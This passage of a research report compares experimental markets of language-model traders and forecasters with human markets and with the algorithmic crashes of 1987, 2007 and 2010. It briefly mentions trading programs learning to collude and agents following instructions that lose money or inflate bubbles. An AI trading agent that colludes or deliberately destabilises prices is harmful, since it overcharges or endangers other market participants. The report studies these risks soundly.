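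Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with people and three with each of six language models. Each single-model market contained 20 copies of the model, all given the same instructions, which closely followed those given to people. The agents could write notes for themselves to read in later rounds. Henning and colleagues also ran three mixed-model markets with four agents from each model. The table gives the root-mean-square distance between the price and 14.

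| Traders | Typical distance from 14 | What the price did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Stayed close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Stayed close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell well below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Rose a little, then fell below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Rose and crashed |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Rose steadily without crashing |
| All six models together | 2.4 | Stayed near 14 in two markets and formed a bubble in one |
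| People (average price) | 20.7 | Rose and crashed |

Even GPT-3.5, which deviated the most of the six models, strayed only a quarter as far from 14 as people did. The bubble in the mixed-model market resembled a human one but had a lower peak, and trading increased near the end. One bubble in three markets shows that a mixture of mostly calm models can produce a bubble, but it is very little evidence of how often this happens.

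No model made much money at the others' expense in the mixed markets. Average final portfolios ranged from 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large, while an agent that never traded could have expected about 674.

### The same models, a different result

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran a 20-round version of the same market with 14 models. Each single-model market had 20 copies of one model, and each mixed-model market had 12 copies of each of two models. The instructions told the agents that a share was worth exactly 14 at all times. On average across all the markets, the price still climbed above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back.

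The table shows the typical distance from 14 for ten of the models, calculated as before.

| Model | With copies of itself | In mixed-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 | 1.9 |
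| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 | 1.4 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appear in both studies. They stayed within about 1 of the fundamental value in Henning and colleagues' markets but were typically 4 or 5 away from it in Ouyang and Sui's, even though they had been told what that value was. The two studies differ in the number of rounds and in the wording of the instructions, and nobody has shown which difference matters. A label such as "rational" or "bubble-prone" that fits a model in one set-up may therefore not fit it in another. Such labels don't carry over between versions of a model either, since Llama 3.1 70B produced the largest bubbles in the table and Llama 3.3 70B produced almost none.

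When two different models traded together, the results mostly fell between those each model produced alone. For example, markets with GPT-4o Mini were calmer when DeepSeek V3 also traded in them. But some pairs did as badly as the worse of the two models did alone.

Results from other kinds of market also conflict. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with language models, traders who order at random and a market maker that sets prices. They gave the models accurate information about the asset's changing value. For each of three model families, the price stayed closer to that value when the models made up more of the market. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested models in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post offers, and found that prices converged on the competitive level less well than they do when people trade.

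### How the agents come to overpay

Ouyang and Sui asked every agent in every round to forecast prices up to ten rounds ahead, and paid for accurate forecasts. The agents extrapolated from price changes, although the asset's constant value of 14 gave them no reason to. After a 10% rise in the latest round, they expected the price ten rounds ahead to be about 4 to 6 percentage points higher than they otherwise would have.

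The agents also acted on their forecasts, buying when they expected a rise, whereas human investors who expect higher returns often act on that expectation surprisingly little. Ouyang and Sui suggest that the agents do so because each one writes down its forecast just before its order, and a language model's next words depend heavily on its last ones. If so, an agent that placed orders without first writing a forecast might act on its beliefs less consistently.

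Ouyang and Sui also found that agents were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be selling when the price was above what they had paid, which they compare with people's habit of selling winning investments too early. This finding is weaker than it looks, because they count 14 as the purchase price of the shares each agent started with. Agents with a "gain" could therefore often sell their shares for more than they were worth, which is a good reason to sell.

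The agents traded more in rounds when their forecasts were further apart, as theories of differing beliefs predict. The link remained after Ouyang and Sui allowed for differences between rounds and between markets, but disagreement alone accounted for only about 3% of the variation in trading volume. The earlier example of Ana and Ben may help explain why. They traded only when the gap between their valuations changed, whereas Ouyang and Sui measured the size of the gap.

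To see what the agents were thinking, Ouyang and Sui had a DeepSeek model score their notes from 0 to 1 for each of twenty ideas from research on bubbles. When the price was above 14, the notes scored about 0.2 higher for "riding the bubble", which means knowingly buying an overpriced asset and planning to sell it in time. Scores for following momentum rose almost as much, while scores for disagreement rose by less than 0.1. Part of the increase for riding the bubble is to be expected, since an agent can hardly write about doing so when the price is 14. Still, it suggests that some agents knowingly overpaid because they planned to resell.

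### Instructions that enlarge or shrink a bubble

Ouyang and Sui next gave every agent in the market an extra instruction that encouraged or discouraged one of the twenty ideas. They don't label the units of their results, which appear to be average prices. Without any extra instruction, the figure was 17.0.

| Idea | When encouraged | When discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| A new era has begun | 22.5 | 14.9 |
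| Follow momentum | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Ride the bubble | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Extrapolate past prices | 20.2 | 14.7 |
| Traders hold different beliefs | 16.8 | 16.3 |
| Losses hurt more than gains please | 14.1 | 16.8 |

Most of the large changes are too big to put down to chance, but the increase from encouraging extrapolation could be due to chance. Fear of losses brought the price almost exactly to 14. Ouyang and Sui conclude that regulators could require calming instructions in commercial trading agents. An owner who hopes to profit from a bubble would have an incentive to write instructions with the opposite effect.

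The instructions about disagreement had no detectable effect in either direction. This is weak evidence against the theory that different beliefs cause bubbles, because all the agents in a market received the same instruction. The theory requires something closer to a market of ten optimists and ten pessimists, and telling 20 copies of a model to think about disagreement doesn't create that split.

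Lopez Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* simulated a stock market and found that agents follow their instructions even when doing so loses them money. The mix of agents affected whether the markets had bubbles or prices that responded too little to news. Ouyang and Sui cite experiments by Cartea and colleagues (2026) on games in which players take turns deciding whether to join a bubble. Letting the models reason for longer made them less likely to join, but some still did.

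### A market made of forecasts

In 2008, Cars Hommes and colleagues published a different experiment, in which people forecast a price and never trade. Six participants each advise a pension fund for 50 periods. A formula turns their forecasts into the price:

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 comes from an interest rate of 5%. If all six forecast 60, the price is 60, which is the fundamental value. If all six forecast 300, the price is 289. Almost any forecast that everybody shares therefore comes nearly true. In terms of the gap between the price and 60, the formula becomes

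today's gap = average forecast of the next gap / 1.05

When people forecast tomorrow's gap, the latest one they have seen is yesterday's. Today's gap is larger than yesterday's only if their average forecast is more than 5% above yesterday's gap, so a gap shrinks if people expect it to stay the same. Brock and Hommes's model, in which traders switch between forecasting rules, works the same way.

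Participants earn up to 1,300 points per period for an accurate forecast and nothing if they miss by more than 7. They know the dividend and the interest rate, so they could work out that the asset is worth 60, but they don't know the formula or how many other forecasters there are. No forecast can exceed 1,000, which they learn only if they try to go higher.

*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in similar forecasting experiments and found that their behavior varied less than people's. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues repeated the 2008 experiment with 15 newer or more varied models, using six copies of one model in each market. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row.

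| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO3-7B-Think | 17 | 100% | 954 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 |
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 95 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 |

The other seven models never formed a bubble. Of the ten without bubbles, only GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash traded at or very near 60 with mostly unbiased forecasts. The rest made systematic errors, but the errors were too small or the models too cautious to start a bubble.

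The threshold of 300 is so high that it would exclude human bubbles of three times fundamental value, like those in the trading market. It would also exclude the overpricing that GPT-4o Mini produced in Ouyang and Sui's experiment, so the model's score of 0% here doesn't contradict their result.

Saxena and colleagues argue that bubbles come from models of middling ability. To produce a bubble, a model must be able to extrapolate a curve, since a straight line rises too slowly, and it must make bold forecasts. A more capable model works out that the asset is worth 60 and forecasts that price. They tested part of this explanation with Qwen3-14B, which formed a bubble every time when it could reason before answering, but not when they switched reasoning off. So more reasoning can cause a weak model to form bubbles, even though still greater ability would prevent them.

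The bubbles also differ in shape. Among people, the price took about 16 periods to peak and then lost half its value in about 3. With Qwen3-14B, the price peaked after about 7 periods and took about 9 more to lose half its value.

Each of these bubbles arose among copies of a single model, with the same instructions and the same price history. Except for Gemini 3 Flash's, the copies' forecasts varied somewhat by chance, but this hardly affected the outcome. For every model except Qwen3-32B, either all runs had a bubble or none did. The six copies of Qwen3-14B all tend to forecast that a rising price will keep rising, and that shared tendency is enough to produce a bubble in this market.

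### Six different models in one market

Saxena and colleagues then built a market from six different models and ran it 50 times, changing only the random numbers. Two of the models (Qwen3-14B and OLMO3-7B-Think) had always formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, and four (R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Gemma3-27B, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash) never had.

| What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|
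| Bubble, with most of the turbulence in the first 25 periods | 30% |
| Bubble, with most of the turbulence in the last 25 periods | 12% |
| Bubble, with turbulence throughout | 10% |
| No bubble, but an unsteady price | 18% |
| No bubble and a steady price, usually near 60 | 30% |

Bubbles formed in 26 of the 50 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 65%. The second row may be the most troubling for anyone watching such a market, because those markets had been fairly calm for half their duration.

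The two bubble-prone models could not have pushed the price as high as it went on their own. If GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash had kept forecasting the fundamental value of 60, the price could not have risen much above 650, even with the other four forecasting the maximum of 1,000. It rose well above 650, so GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash or both must have stopped forecasting the fundamental value.

Saxena and colleagues also split the forecasters' squared errors into two parts, using the same identity that Aitchison and colleagues applied to crowds of models. One part measures how far individual forecasts lay from the group's average, and the other, the shared error, measures how far that average lay from the price. The shared error made up 41% of the total, so even six different models erred together to a considerable extent.

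The other 59% is the share of the forecasting error that came from disagreement, not the share of the bubble that disagreement caused. The price here follows the forecasts, so the models can forecast it fairly well even in a large bubble. If all six models forecast 300 in every period, the price would be 289 each time. They would not disagree at all and their shared error would be modest, but the price would be almost five times what the asset is worth.

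### Why do stronger models join the bubble?

Saxena and colleagues put either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash into a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B to observe how a single model changes its strategy. Both models began by forecasting a price of 60. Once the price had moved away from 60, that forecast earned them nothing, and both switched to following the trend. The traders in Brock and Hommes's model switch rules for the same reason.

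Switching is sensible because the experiment rewards forecasters only for predicting the asset's price, not for knowing what it is worth, and five Qwens largely determine that price. But neither model switched perfectly, since both earned well under half of the 1,300 points available.

GPT-5 Mini switched in stages, first blending its estimate of fundamental value with the trend and later relying on the trend alone. Gemini 3 Flash soon began predicting the other forecasters' answers and based its own forecast on those predictions. The table compares the resulting bubbles with those from six Qwen models.

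| Sixth forecaster | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve | Its points per period | Each Qwen's points per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 536 | 388 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320 | 406 |

The price formula explains why one model made the bubble sharper and the other made it gentler. Suppose the five Qwens forecast 300. If a sixth forecaster chooses 180, the midpoint between 60 and 300, the price will be 270. If it expects the Qwens to raise their forecasts further, it might choose 400, and the price will be 304. A forecaster that tries to anticipate the others therefore pushes the price further in the direction they are already moving it. The same happens when the price is falling, which is when Gemini 3 Flash made the larger difference.

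Gemini understood the other traders better than GPT-5 Mini did, and it earned more but made the price less stable. GPT-5 Mini adapted slowly, which steadied the price, but it earned less than the Qwen models around it. An owner choosing between the two on past earnings would pick Gemini. All of these markets still had a bubble, so a single stronger model could change the bubble's shape but not prevent it.

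The result might be different if the models could trade. A trader that is sure the price of an asset worth 60 will fall from 300 can sell any shares it owns, or sell short if the rules allow, and wait. That trader eventually gains from being right about the value, while a forecaster with the same view loses points in every period until the crash.

### What do these traders disagree about?

In all of these bubble experiments, the agents either know what the asset is worth or have the figures to work it out. They may disagree about what the other agents will do, and so about the next price, but they have no reason to disagree about the dividends. The same was true of the people in Weitzel and colleagues' markets, whereas the traders in Harrison and Kreps's model do disagree about the dividends.

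The bubbles still meet Werner's strict definition whenever every agent accepts the stated value. If all 20 copies of GPT-4o Mini accept that a share is worth 14, a price of 24 is more than any of them would pay for a share they had to keep. Such a bubble can form even if the agents have the same priors about the payments, because they don't satisfy the other assumptions of the no-trade theorems. With a known last round, traders whose rationality was common knowledge would never pay more than 14. Henning and colleagues warn the agents in their instructions that other traders may not always make the best decisions, so rationality isn't common knowledge from the start.

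The rules also leave pessimists with little influence, because both trading experiments forbid short selling. Lopez Lira's market also forbids it by default. The forecasting experiment has no trading. None of the three main studies compared the same AI market with and without short sales, as Weitzel and colleagues did with human traders.

Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model, and Saxena and colleagues ran only six for each commercial model. Saxena and colleagues also tried only one mixture of six models, and a different mixture might have always or never produced bubbles. All the models in these studies are older than the strongest ones of late 2026. Llama and Gemini each went from producing large bubbles to almost none between versions, so results for older models are a poor guide to how their successors will trade.

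The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the experiments. Saxena and colleagues checked by searching the models' explanations for signs of recognition and by asking each model to name the experiment and its main result. Five of the fifteen showed some knowledge of it: o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which it had not been given. None of the five showed knowledge of how high the human bubbles went.

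All three models that stayed near 60 are on that list, so they may have stayed steady partly because they recognized the experiment. Recognition can't be the whole explanation, since o3 also recognized it and formed a bubble in every run. Qwen3-14B, whose bubbles were the most like people's, showed no sign of having seen the experiment.

None of these experiments gave AI traders different priors about what an asset pays. Galanis gave them different information but a common prior, and the bubble experiments gave them all the same facts about the payments. Lopez Lira's work may come closest, because an instruction that an agent keeps following even when it loses money acts much like a prior that no evidence can change.

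An experimenter could fill this gap by using the numbers from Harrison and Kreps's example. Half of the agents would receive group A's odds and half group B's, and all would know both. The experimenter could then calculate exactly what each group would pay to keep the asset forever, and check whether the market price rises above both amounts. A second market, in which every agent has the same odds, would show how much of any bubble comes from trend-following alone. A third market that allowed short sales would test whether the pessimists can bring the price down.

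But an agent that is told what odds to believe is only imitating a prior. A harder version of the experiment would assign no odds and have agents built on different models read the same ambiguous company news. The experimenter would ask each agent the most it would pay for a share it had to keep forever, once before trading began and again after every announcement.

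## Has the instability of algorithmic trading come from disagreement or from sameness?

Computer programs took part in the crash of October 1987, the losses of quantitative hedge funds in August 2007, and the "flash crash" of May 2010. In 1987 and 2007, many investors did nearly the same thing at once. In 2010, programs with quite different purposes reacted to one another's trades. Disagreement among programs about what shares were worth does not seem to have caused any of these events.

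Traders can buy and sell heavily without disagreeing about what an asset is worth. Suppose the price of an asset drops from 60 to 40 as Ana sells to Ben. They may disagree, because Ana has heard some news and now values it at 30 while Ben values it at 50. Or both might still value it at 60, but Ana has to repay a lender and Ben has so little spare cash that he will buy only at a bargain price. The two cases can leave the same record of prices and volumes, so telling them apart requires finding out why Ana sold.

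### October 1987: a shared rule for selling

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%. In *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, Shiller (1988) described this as by far the biggest one-day drop in American stock market history.

Many people blamed portfolio insurance. A fund that uses it sells shares, or futures (contracts that fix the price of a later sale), when prices fall and buys them back when prices rise. Suppose a fund has 10,000, a share costs 100, and the price will move up or down by 10 twice. The fund buys 50 shares and keeps the other 5,000 in cash. If the price falls to 90, it sells all 50 shares. If the price rises to 110, it borrows 500 and buys 50 more. The fund ends with 11,500 if the price rises twice and 9,500 in every other case. A fund that held 100 shares throughout would end with 8,000 if the price fell twice.

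This rule contains no estimate of what a share is worth, and it works only if somebody will buy at 90. A single fund can count on finding a buyer, but funds were protecting between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares this way, as a member of the task force that investigated the crash recalls in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*.

A little arithmetic shows why the amount matters. Suppose each 1% fall in prices makes the insured funds sell enough to push prices down by another k%. Those sales trigger more sales, and so on, which gives

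total fall = first fall × (1 + k + k² + …) = first fall / (1 − k)

If k is 0.4, news that would otherwise lower prices by 3% lowers them by 5%. If twice as much money follows the rule and k rises to 0.8, the same news lowers them by 15%.

*Stock Market Crashes* (1993), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, calls this kind of explanation the "Cascade Theory" and describes it as possibly the most widely held view of the crash. In this theory, selling by insured funds pushed the price of index futures below the price of the underlying shares. Index arbitrageurs, who profit from such gaps, then bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market. The arbitrageurs bought what the insured funds sold, but the two groups didn't need to disagree about what shares were worth.

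The insured portfolios were large enough to make a cascade plausible, but their size doesn't show how much of the fall the cascade caused. Economists have also blamed interest rates and the end of a speculative bubble. If there was a bubble, disagreement could have helped raise prices for months before a shared selling rule helped bring them down in a day.

*A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2006) describes how the crash also severely impaired the working of the markets, and how the Federal Reserve responded. Before trading opened the next morning, the Fed's chairman promised to support the financial system with liquidity (ready money). That helps if traders are short of cash, but it doesn't resolve disagreement about what shares are worth.

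### August 2007: the same portfolio in many hands

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered unprecedented losses. The press reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% at some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds. Most of these funds owned shares that their models ranked highly and had sold short an equal value of shares that their models ranked poorly, so a rise or fall in the whole market should have made little difference to them.

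Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better.

| Day | S&P 500 index | Simulated strategy | Simulated strategy with borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | +0.6% | −1.2% | −4.6% |
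| Wednesday 8 August | +1.4% | −2.8% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 August | −3.0% | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 August | 0.0% | +5.9% | +23.7% |

The last column assumes that a fund with 100 of its own money owns shares worth 400 and has sold short another 400. If the shares it owns do 1% worse than the ones it has sold short, the fund loses 4.

Khandani and Lo infer that one or more large funds had to sell in a hurry, perhaps because they had lost money on mortgage securities and their lenders wanted more collateral. Those trades pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned and pushed up the prices of shares they had sold short. The similar funds lost money and cut their own positions to limit the risk, which caused more losses. On Friday most of the price changes reversed, which suggests the funds had not been wrong about the shares. A fund that stayed invested all week would have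 lost about 2% to 6%, depending on how it adjusted its positions, while one that closed its positions on Thursday night would have lost more than a quarter of its money.

The funds had arrived at similar portfolios without copying each other. They searched the same historical data and found the same patterns, and many used the same few commercial risk models. Khandani and Lo use a thought experiment to show that the quality of the models hardly matters. In it, many funds buy every share with an odd identification number and sell short every share with an even one, though none of them believes the numbers predict returns. If one large fund has to close its positions quickly, all the others lose money.

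Competition had also made the funds more fragile. As more money went into such strategies, the simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. To match its 1998 return in 2007, a fund needed positions worth about nine times its own money, up from twice. Any manager who borrowed less than the others would have reported worse results, so managers had little reason to be the first to cut their borrowing.

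The simulated strategy buys shares that have fallen, which would normally steady prices. After that week's losses, it would have bought even more of the shares that had dropped. The funds sold because their lenders and their own risk limits overrode their models. The dangerous similarity between funds was therefore partly in their borrowing and risk limits, not only in their forecasts. Two funds with opposite opinions about most shares would have been safer from each other's sales, but if they shared a lender, its demand for more collateral could still have forced both to sell.

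Khandani and Lo suggest that prices recovered on Friday either because the selling had ended or because investors with fresh money recognized the bargains. They explain that the recovery was incomplete because some buyers presumably suspected the sellers of having private information, the same caution that underlies the no-trade theorems. A seller without such information can reduce this suspicion by announcing a large sale in advance, a practice called sunshine trading, but a fund in trouble has good reasons to keep quiet.

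Khandani and Lo call their conclusions tentative because they are based on one simple strategy and no inside information. Khandani and Lo (2011) later examined records of individual trades and found signs of two waves of selling, one lasting 45 minutes on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. They also concluded that market makers, who buy and sell throughout the day, temporarily withdrew from 8 August. So the later losses probably reflect a lack of buyers as well as similarity among the sellers.

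### May 2010: different programs, one crash

The flash crash lasted about 36 minutes. Staff of the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced its start to futures on the S&P 500 index. The table is based on their report, as summarized in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

| Time on 6 May 2010 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
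| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought about 3,300 contracts, sell some 2,000 of them, and the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more than before, while the price falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's system automatically stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading restarts, and the price steadies and begins to recover |
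| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it started |

The fund company was selling to protect shares it already owned, not to speculate. The damage came from its program, which was set to sell, each minute, 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, points out that this selling raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. On an earlier occasion, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price and time. On 6 May it took 20 minutes, in a market that was already nervous.

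Fast traders supplied much of that extra volume. They buy and sell all day but avoid holding large positions, so when they had bought a few thousand contracts they tried to sell them, often to each other. The official report compares the contracts to a hot potato. In the worst 14 seconds, fast traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they added to their holdings. In Harris and Raviv's model, heavy trading is a sign that people interpret news differently. Here a handful of firms could produce heavy trading because they all avoided large positions, even if they agreed on what the 500 companies in the index were worth. They may still have disagreed about where the price would go in the next second.

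*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used records that showed which account was on each side of every trade. It picked out the 16 most active accounts among those that regularly bought and sold without building up large positions. These accounts made up 34% of all trading on the three days before the crash, but their combined holdings never went above about 4,000 contracts on those days or on the day of the crash, about a twentieth of what the fund company wanted to sell. When prices plunged, the relationship between these fast traders' holdings and price changes stayed much as it had been on the previous days, and their usual trading could not absorb so large a sale.

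In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the fast traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. While prices were falling, investors reducing their positions for the day sold a net 84,000 or so contracts, but investors adding to theirs bought only a net 50,000 or so. Traders willing to hold contracts for longer than the fast traders bought most of the difference, and many of these buyers were probably selling shares elsewhere at the same time. In an article for LSE, the same four economists stress that such a crash can happen without important news about what companies are worth.

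The size of the sale alone does not easily explain the recovery. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when trading paused for five seconds. It sold the rest, more than half of the total, by 2:51, while the price was rising. After the pause, enough traders were willing to buy.

Sameness played a larger part in the separate crisis in ordinary shares. When prices moved too far, many firms' trading systems shut down automatically. Their staff then had to decide whether the prices were errors, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. According to the official report, one firm's withdrawal may not matter much, but a crisis can develop when many withdraw at the same time. With so few genuine offers left, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

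Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported industry doubts about the official account and suggested that the hot potato might be a misleading explanation. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund company's program never placed orders that would trade immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen later found that about half of its orders were of that kind. They put more weight on a breakdown in the usual link between the futures and a fund that tracks the same index. These explanations differ about which program did the most harm, but none of them relies on traders having different priors about the value of shares.

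### What programs do on ordinary days

Trading programs spend very little of their time in crashes, and their everyday record is better. Galanis cites Hendershott and colleagues (2011) and Brogaard and colleagues (2014) as part of an established body of research finding that algorithmic and high-frequency trading improve liquidity (the ability to trade without moving the price much) and price discovery (the process by which new information gets into prices).

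Records from May 2010 show that faster price discovery can cost other traders money. Kirilenko and colleagues looked at the last 100 contracts traded at the best available selling price before that price rose. On the three calm days, fast traders made 58% of the purchases that took up these last offers, compared with 34% of purchases that took up offers at other times. In a simplified example from the 2014 version of the paper, buyers are willing to take only 100 more contracts at 1,000. Fast traders sell them those 100 and offer to buy at 999.75, the next price down. If others keep selling, the fast traders make $1,250 between them, and the price reaches its new level a few milliseconds sooner at the expense of slower traders.

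Chaboud and colleagues' 2014 study of currency markets is the most direct test of whether similar programs make prices unstable. They found that computers' trades were more correlated than humans' trades, but that volatility did not clearly rise as a result.

One common type of computer trade shows how this is possible. If a euro costs 1.20 dollars and a pound costs 1.50 dollars, a euro should cost 0.80 pounds. Suppose it costs 0.81. A program can turn one euro into 0.81 pounds, then into 1.215 dollars, and then into 1.0125 euros. If fifty programs notice this, they will all sell euros for pounds until the price falls to 0.80 and there is no longer a reason to trade. By contrast, when an insured fund sold in 1987, it lowered the price and so gave the other insured funds a reason to sell.

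Correlated trading is therefore a poor measure of danger unless we know how each trade affects the next one. The trading of the quantitative funds of 2007 could either steady the market or destabilize it. In normal times they bought stocks that had fallen, which may have made the market calmer. Khandani and Lo add that the calm made the strategy look safe, which helped to justify more borrowing.

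Galanis also cites Weller, who showed in 2018 that algorithmic trading can reduce how much information people gather, so prices reflect less about what companies are worth. A possible explanation follows from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument. Suppose Ana can spend 50 on research to learn that a share priced at 50 is really worth 60, and she wants to buy 10 shares. If she pays 52 on average, she gains 80, or 30 after the cost of the research. If fast programs spot her first orders and buy ahead of her, she may pay 56 on average. She then gains only 40, less than the research cost, so next time she won't do it. A market could therefore react faster to each order while fewer of its traders do their own research. If the remaining traders rely on the same public data, their errors will probably be more alike.

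Galanis reports that Colliard and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that algorithmic market makers struggle to learn competitive prices. In the simulations by Dou and colleagues mentioned earlier, trading programs learned to collude. Programs that behave alike may therefore overcharge everyone else for years without causing a crash. However, Dugast and Foucault (2025) found that abundant data makes prices more informative, so cheaper information may offset some of the loss that Weller described.

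Cheng and colleagues found that disagreement among AI services about headlines is linked to lower returns, which is the closest thing to evidence of harmful disagreement in today's markets. But the link seems to come from people who consult chatbots, and the difference in returns is a fraction of a percent in a week, far smaller than the events of 1987, 2007 or 2010.

### Programs that had nothing to disagree about

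Most of the programs in this record did not estimate value, so they could hardly have disagreed about it. The record therefore doesn't show that sameness is dangerous and disagreement is safe.

| Program | What made it sell | Did the decision to sell need an estimate of value? |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurance, 1987 | The price had fallen | No |
| Index arbitrage, 1987 | Shares cost more than futures | No |
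| Quantitative funds, 2007 | Losses, lenders and risk limits | No, although choosing the shares often did |
| Fund company's program, 2010 | Other people were trading | No |
| Fast traders, 2010 | They already held too many contracts | No |

The fast traders also held their contracts too briefly to create the kind of bubble that Harrison and Kreps described. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues estimate that the fast traders took about 140 seconds to halve their holdings. A buyer who overpays for a share in the hope of reselling it to an optimist may have to wait weeks for one. If programs had traded during such a slow bubble, economists would probably have attributed it to the beliefs of the programs' owners.

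Language models that read company reports and estimate what a share is worth can disagree about a company's value and hold their positions for months. Portfolio insurance and the flash crash provide almost no evidence about what happens when traders disagree in this way, so the theory and the laboratory experiments remain the better guide to bubbles among such models.

The events of 2007 apply more directly to AI agents. Funds that searched the same data found the same patterns, and language models that learned from the same text may favour the same shares. Each fund also underestimated how many others held similar positions, and the owner of an AI agent would find that just as hard to judge. Good forecasts would not protect the owner, because a forced sale by one agent lowers the value of what the others hold.

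Using different models would help only if the agents' other rules also varied. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents run on different models and disagree about most companies, but both hold shares in the same bank and both owners have written "sell everything if you are down 10%". A fall in the bank's shares could make both agents sell all their holdings, including shares they still value above the market price. Robinhood's customers have some protection, since their agents could initially use only the money in a separate account. An agent that hasn't borrowed can't receive a demand for more collateral, but its owner can still give it a selling rule.

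The frantic trading of May 2010 is less likely to recur in the same form, because a language model that takes several seconds to reason about an order can't pass contracts back and forth at that speed. But it could hand a large order to a conventional execution program, as the fund company did, and choose a setting that ignores the price. The agent would need to make only that one bad decision, and faster programs would then carry out the trading.

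Language models may also be harder to predict in an emergency than these older programs. People wrote the older rules by hand, so investigators could describe the fund company's program in one sentence and work out what it would do at any volume. Nobody can do that for a language model, whose answer may depend on the wording of the news or vary between two runs. Not being bound to a fixed rule might be useful, though. When trading systems shut down in 2010, people had to decide whether the strange prices were errors, and a language model could consider that question at once and perhaps buy. But if thousands of agents run on a few models and see the same falling prices, they may all reach the same wrong answer, perhaps that there has been a disaster they haven't read about yet.

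## Is a market of AI traders safer when they agree or when they disagree?

AI traders that think alike have less reason to bet against each other, but they are more likely to make the same mistakes. Whether agreement or disagreement does more harm depends largely on whether pessimists can sell short. Traders that follow similar risk rules can also all sell at once, whatever they think the assets are worth.

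### One hundred traders, with and without shared errors

Suppose 100 AI agents value the same asset, and each agent's error has a standard deviation of 10. If r is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the standard deviations of the group's error and of the gap between two agents are

error of the average valuation = 10 × √((1 + 99r)/100)

gap between two agents' valuations = 10 × √(2(1 − r))

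| Correlation between errors | Error of the average valuation | Gap between two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 14.1 |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 11.0 |
| 0.7 | 8.4 | 7.7 |

The last two rows use the correlations that Begin and colleagues measured between small models from different families and between copies of one model. Going from the first row to the last nearly halves the gap that gives two agents a reason to bet, but it makes the group's average valuation eight times less accurate. At a correlation of 0.7, adding more agents would barely reduce that error.

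If the agents can sell short freely, the price follows their average valuation, so the market is more accurate when they disagree. A ban on short selling can reverse this. The next table shows the typical gap between the price and what it would be if every agent knew the asset's true value. Like the earlier formula for Miller's argument, it assumes that valuations are spread evenly around their average.

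| | Uncorrelated errors | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Free short selling | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| No short selling, and agents want a discount of 5 for bearing risk | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| No short selling, and agents don't mind risk | 17.3 | 12.7 |

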